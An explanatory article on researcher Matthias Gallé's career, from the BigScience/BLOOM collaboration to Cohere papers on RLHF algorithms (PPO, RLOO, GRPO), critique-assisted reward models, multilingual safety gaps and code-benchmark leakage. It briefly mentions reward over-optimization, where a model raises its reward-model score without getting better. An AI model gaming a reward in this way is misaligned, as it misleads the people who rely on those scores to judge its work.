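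At the end of the project, the organisers surveyed the participants. Respondents rated the project very highly, and most thought it had achieved almost all its goals. Almost 70% said they would join a follow-up, and nobody ruled it out. They rated communication much higher within working groups than between them. Some who joined late had struggled to get oriented, and some disliked the dominance of English in a project on multilingual technology. When asked what they would change, most wanted more steering, earlier entry or more funding.

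Only 24 people answered, about 2% of those who registered. People who had drifted away were presumably less likely to reply, so the high ratings are weak evidence of what the typical participant thought. The complaints are more useful, because they came from people who mostly liked the project and because they match problems the organisers themselves described.

### What the organisers would have done differently

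Akiki and colleagues concluded that a very large open collaboration in machine learning was possible, and credited part of its success to a deliberate effort to involve people from many countries and disciplines. This is an insiders' judgement, since three of the seven authors worked at Hugging Face, and Wolf, Ilić and Gallé had helped to run the project. Akiki and colleagues were still fairly candid about the trade-offs.

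BigScience remained an informal collaboration of volunteers rather than becoming a legal entity, partly because creating one would have taken too long. This made it easier to join, especially for company employees, who would otherwise have needed their managers' approval. But it made joining harder at companies whose lawyers had a strong say in what employees did. It also left BigScience with no way to pay contributors or cover costs other than computing, such as fees for licensed data. The work depended on volunteers' enthusiasm and on how much time their jobs left them.

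Deciding by consensus was also hard to reconcile with deadlines. The supercomputer was available only for a limited period, so the training data had to be ready on time whether or not discussions had finished. Hugging Face often solved the problem by assigning its own resources. Akiki and colleagues considered it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much without these resources. They also stressed the help of two Hugging Face programme managers, one full-time and one part-time, and urged future projects to pay for such posts early. Jernite, Ilić and colleagues (2022) report in *Social Context of LLMs* that Gallé's co-chair Ilić held a post of this kind at Hugging Face.

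BigScience was only partly self-governing. It spread advice and research widely, but it relied on one company, which kept the work moving, supplied the general chair and hosted the discussions. The arrangement seems to have worked, though it would be hard to copy without a similarly committed host.

The breadth of the project caused further difficulties. A much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model by filtering an existing collection of web text. Akiki and colleagues argued that this would have defeated the purpose of involving lawyers, ethicists and social scientists from the beginning, and contrasted their approach with "train first, ask questions later".

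But the questions depended on one another. Ideally, the participants would have agreed on rules for handling data before looking for sources, then prepared the text, analysed it and revised the rules in light of the analysis. Because the training date was fixed, they had to do much of this in parallel, "with more or less success". Planning was also harder because nobody had known at the outset how many people would join or what skills they would bring, and the goals had to stay flexible enough to suit newcomers. The paper expressed the hope that later projects could define their scope better and map in advance which tasks depended on which.

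### After BigScience

Some working groups carried on after the closing workshop. By late 2022, BigScience had led to at least 16 papers besides those on BLOOM and ROOTS, and to a consortium on models of speech and text with funding from the European Commission. It had also produced two follow-up projects: BigCode, on models for programming code, and BigLAM, on data from libraries, archives and museums. In November 2022, readers of the supercomputing publication HPCwire voted BLOOM the best collaboration in their field.

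OpenLLM-France, a more recent French project, followed BigScience in having a company at the centre of an open community and training its model on a public supercomputer. The community, led by the software company LINAGORA, trained the multilingual model Lucie-7B on Jean Zay with support from IDRIS staff, according to GENCI's *Lucie-7B* (2025). It was smaller than BigScience, with just over 360 individual and company members, according to FOSDEM's *From OpenLLM-France to OpenLLM-Europe*, a conference listing. Lucie-7B has seven billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth as many as BLOOM. The project's stated aim was to correct leading models' bias towards English, which BigScience's founders had also complained about in 2021.

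## Work at Cohere on human feedback, safety data and code, from 2022

Gallé joined Cohere in September 2022, two months after BigScience released BLOOM. Former Google researchers had founded the company in 2019, according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. Cohere's author page lists Gallé's title as "Manager of Technical Staff", slightly different from the one on The Org, and neither profile is dated. The only article on the author page announces a text summarization tool. Gallé had also worked on summarization in Grenoble. The latest dated evidence of his work for Cohere is a 2025 paper on the company's translation model.

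### How human feedback trains a language model

A language model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. A model with further training named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

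Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is part of that further training. Developers first train the model on good example answers. They then ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The difference between two scores translates into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer, so a 2-point lead means a probability of 88%. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

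The algorithm usually works with a corrected score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

*r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref is the same probability for a copy of the model frozen at the start of training. The second term penalises answers that have become much more likely than they were at the start, and β sets the size of the penalty. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues noted in *Back to Basics* (2024) that training without this penalty makes the model's text less coherent.

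The usual algorithm for the last stage was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which can require four models in memory at once: the language model, its frozen copy, the reward model and a "critic". After each token, the critic predicts the final score, so PPO can estimate which tokens raised or lowered it. PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can change the model. If a token had a probability of 10% when the model wrote the answer and the limit is a fifth, PPO stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 12%. PPO takes a lot of memory and is notoriously hard to tune.

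### The case against PPO

Gallé is listed third of eight authors on *Back to Basics*. The first author, Arash Ahmadian, and four others worked at Cohere For AI, the company's research lab. *Back to Basics* argues that most of PPO's components solve a problem that RLHF does not have. Researchers designed PPO for programs that start from random behaviour, where a few unlucky trials can produce a large, destructive update. A pretrained language model starts out competent, and at each step it gives nearly all the probability to a few of the tokens in its vocabulary, so its updates are much less erratic.

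They tested this by varying or removing parts of PPO, using a model with seven billion parameters. The setting λ controls how much PPO relies on the critic. At 0, it relies heavily on the critic, which reduces random variation but introduces the critic's errors. At 1, it uses the actual final score, which is noisier but unbiased. Of the four values they tried, 1 gave the highest reward, and the reward fell steadily as λ fell. PPO's limit on updates took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it helped slightly, if anything.

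Ahmadian and colleagues also objected that PPO treats each token as a separate action, although the reward model scores only complete answers. They therefore treated the whole answer as one action, which allowed them to use REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE makes an answer more likely if its score is above a baseline and less likely if it is below. A simple baseline is the average of all scores so far in training.

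A better one comes from REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019. The model writes *k* answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average score of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The result, *A*, is called the advantage. Suppose that four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6:

| Score | Average of the other three | Advantage |
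|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

Training strongly raises the probability of the last answer and lowers the probabilities of the first two. The third answer has no effect. Scores of 11, 12, 13 and 16 would give the same advantages, because only the differences between scores within the group matter. RLOO needs no critic, which removes one of the four models, but the language model has to write several answers to every prompt.

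### What the experiments found

Ahmadian and colleagues used two public datasets. TL;DR Summarize has about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data has about 112,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. They trained Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, on both datasets, and Llama, with seven billion, on HH only. GPT-4 then judged how often the trained models' summaries beat those from the model before RLHF, and how often their chatbot answers beat the ones people had preferred in HH.

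They also tested two rivals that avoid reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the human comparisons themselves, without a reward model. RAFT has the model write several answers and trains it only on the best one. These are the win rates, in per cent:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
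| RLOO, two answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, four answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, two answers | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Plain policy gradient is PPO without the limit on updates and with λ set to 1. It still treats each token as an action and learns a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues reported that it beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points, although the smallest gap in their results is 2.8 points.

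The abstract's claim that simple REINFORCE-style methods beat both PPO and DPO goes slightly further than these numbers. On the HH data, DPO beat both plain policy gradient and REINFORCE with an average baseline. Only RLOO beat DPO in every comparison, and its lead on Llama with two answers was just 0.3 points.

The largest gap, on HH with Llama, also looks suspicious. RLOO with four answers beat PPO by 32.1 points, but the PPO model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. Answers that short suggest that something probably went wrong in the PPO training. That fits the complaint that PPO is hard to tune, but it makes the gap a poor estimate of how much worse a well-tuned PPO would be. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledged that they had not checked GPT-4's ratings against human judgments and had not studied over-optimization, where a model learns to score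 higher on the reward model without getting better.

The comparison with RAFT is more convincing, since the two methods can use the same number of answers. RLOO outperformed RAFT in all six such comparisons. It was also more robust when Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the scores. Noise can easily change which answer ranks first. RAFT then trains on the wrong answer, while RLOO still learns from the others.

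### What later work kept

The best-known relative of RLOO is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeekMath and later used to train its reasoning model R1. Like RLOO, GRPO uses no critic and compares several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the whole group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. For scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60.

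Lambert shows that, without the division, the two calculations differ only by a constant factor. Subtracting the average gives −2, −1, 0 and 3, and multiplying these by 4/3 gives the RLOO advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Lambert points out that this extra weight can be useful. If only one of eight attempts at a hard problem succeeds, that attempt may be the most valuable in the batch.

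*Back to Basics* had found PPO's limit on updates unnecessary, but GRPO kept it, partly for practical reasons. Developers often take several training steps on one batch of answers, or generate answers and train the model on separate systems that get out of sync. The answers then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and the algorithm has to correct for the difference, which RLOO doesn't do. Ahmadian and colleagues had tested a setting in which the model changed slowly, so their result doesn't carry over to these cases.

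Lambert explains that the limit can also cause trouble, because a token outside the permitted range may contribute nothing to learning, even if it is a rare but crucial step in a chain of reasoning. CISPO, a more recent algorithm, returns to a REINFORCE-style formula and limits only how heavily each token counts. Another, GSPO, applies the limit to whole answers because the reward also applies to whole answers. *Back to Basics* had given a similar reason for treating an answer as one action. Its case against the critic has held up better than its case against limits on updates. PPO's critic still has one benefit, which is that it can assign different credit to different tokens, while RLOO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

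### Critiques for reward models

RLOO depends on the reward model as much as PPO does. Reward models need expensive human comparisons, and they can rely on superficial features such as answer length. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) tried giving the reward model a written critique of each answer. Zihuiwen Ye of the University of Oxford did the work as an intern at Cohere, and Gallé was the last of six authors.

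A language model first writes a critique of each answer separately, covering points such as whether it is true and follows the instructions. The reward model then reads the prompt, the answer and the critique together. During training it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+, c_+) - r(x, y_-, c_-) - m\big)$$

where *y*₊ is the answer people preferred, *y*₋ is the other one, *c*₊ and *c*₋ are the critiques, and σ turns the difference into a probability. The margin *m* is larger when people rated the preferred answer as much better, so the reward model has to separate the two scores by more.

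Ye and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 human comparisons, starting from three different language models. They took critiques from six models and tested how often each reward model scored the better of two answers higher. GPT-4 Turbo generally wrote the most useful critiques. This is how much they helped, in per cent correct:

| Starting model | Critiques | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | PandaLM |
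|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Base | None | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 25.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Base | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 | 42.1 |
| Command-35B-Base | None | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 36.8 |
| Command-35B-Base | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 | 50.7 |
| Command R | None | 38.6 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 | 63.4 |
| Command R | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 | 51.3 |

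Both base models, which had only learned to predict text, improved on every test, by as much as 20 points in reasoning. Ye and colleagues estimated that one good critique was as useful as about 40 ordinary human comparisons. Bad critiques could do harm, and those from the small LLaMA2-7B-Chat cut the LLaMA reward model's safety score from 60% to 39%.

With Command R, a further-trained version of Command-35B-Base, the best critiques made four of the five results worse. Command R without critiques also beat the base model with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques on four of the five tests. Anyone who already has a well-trained model would probably do better to start from it and skip the critiques, which also require extra computation every time the reward model scores an answer. The low chat scores are another reason for caution, since guessing would get half of those pairs right.

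Gallé also worked on written feedback in *LLMCrit* (2024), as last author with Weizhe Yuan and Pengfei Liu. The method extracts criteria from the guidelines for a task, such as writing Python code or the introduction to a paper, and gives a language model examples of how to apply each one.

### Safety data and the language gap

Human comparisons are an even less certain guide to whether an answer is safe. Elle Michelle Yang, Gallé and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant examined the labels people give to safety data in *"There Are No Solutions, Only Trade-Offs"*, a 2024 workshop paper listed in ML Anthology's *Gallé, Matthias*. The title implies that there is no single correct way to label such data.

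*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI safety testing in mental health, cites the DICES dataset, in which people's demographic characteristics systematically predicted their disagreements about safety. Using experts may not resolve such disagreements, since earlier work found that experts often add new ones based on their professional perspectives. This is a problem for RLHF because if half the labellers call an answer safe and half call it dangerous, a reward model trained on the average learns a middling score that reflects neither view. Keeping the disagreement in the data avoids that, but someone must still decide what the model should do.

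Gallé also co-wrote *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), which addresses policymakers as well as researchers. It argues that language models remain less capable and less safe in many languages than in the few that dominate globally. It recommends that people working in policy and governance support multilingual dataset creation, transparency and research. These recommendations are the group's rather than his alone, but they are the closest Gallé has come to a public position on AI safety policy.

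The concern has since spread to the wider industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports emerging evidence that safety can get worse outside English, but says the cause is unclear. If a chatbot answers a dangerous request in Yoruba that it would refuse in English, the model, a separate filter, or both may have failed. The Forum therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. More multilingual training data might fix the model but not the filter.

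### Tests for code

Gallé's other main subject at Cohere was models that write computer code. Developers test these models on sets of programming problems, and a score means little if the model has already seen the answers. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), by Alexandre Matton and colleagues, with Gallé as the last of ten authors, presents evidence of three ways scores can become misleading. The problems may appear in the training data directly, or indirectly through training examples written by another model. Developers who repeatedly choose between versions of a model by their score on one test will also end up with a version that suits that test, even if no answer leaked.

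Matton and colleagues responded with a new benchmark, Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), with 161 coding tasks and their solutions. They released it publicly, so anyone can check the results, but the tasks can also end up in later training data. A new benchmark can't prevent the third problem either, once developers use it to choose between models.

Commit0 (2025) sets the task of writing a whole software library from scratch. This is much harder than writing a short solution because the library's parts have to work together, so a mistake in one function can break many others. Wenting Zhao was the first author and Gallé the sixth of seven, according to ML Anthology.

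Gallé also co-wrote *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, which csauthors.net's bibliography dates to September 2025. Verification here means checking whether generated code is correct, usually by running tests on it. The title describes this step as a limit on training. Lenient tests let wrong programs into the training data, while overly strict ones also exclude good programs.

### Company models and former Naver colleagues

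Gallé is credited on several of Cohere's own models. The csauthors.net list includes the 2025 reports on Command A, a language model for businesses, and Aya Vision, a multilingual model that handles images as well as text. It also includes a 2024 paper on merging several trained models into one. These credits don't show what Gallé contributed. On *Command-A-Translate* (2025), for example, Gallé is ninth of 17 authors, but all the names after the first, Tom Kocmi, are in alphabetical order.

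Command A Translate adapts Command A to translation. According to the abstract in the ACL Anthology, its developers selected training examples partly by difficulty, which they considered their main innovation, and trained the model with DPO. Four of them, Marzieh Fadaee, Gallé, Julia Kreutzer and Ahmet Üstün, had also co-written *Back to Basics*, which found DPO worse than RLOO in every comparison. *Back to Basics* did not test translation, so the choice of DPO doesn't contradict it, but evidently they did not consider RLOO the best method for every task.

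Üstün and Alexandre Bérard, who also co-wrote the translation paper, had worked with Gallé on the denoising adapters at Naver. Bérard is Gallé's most frequent co-author in the ACL Anthology, with four joint papers, and Üstün has three.
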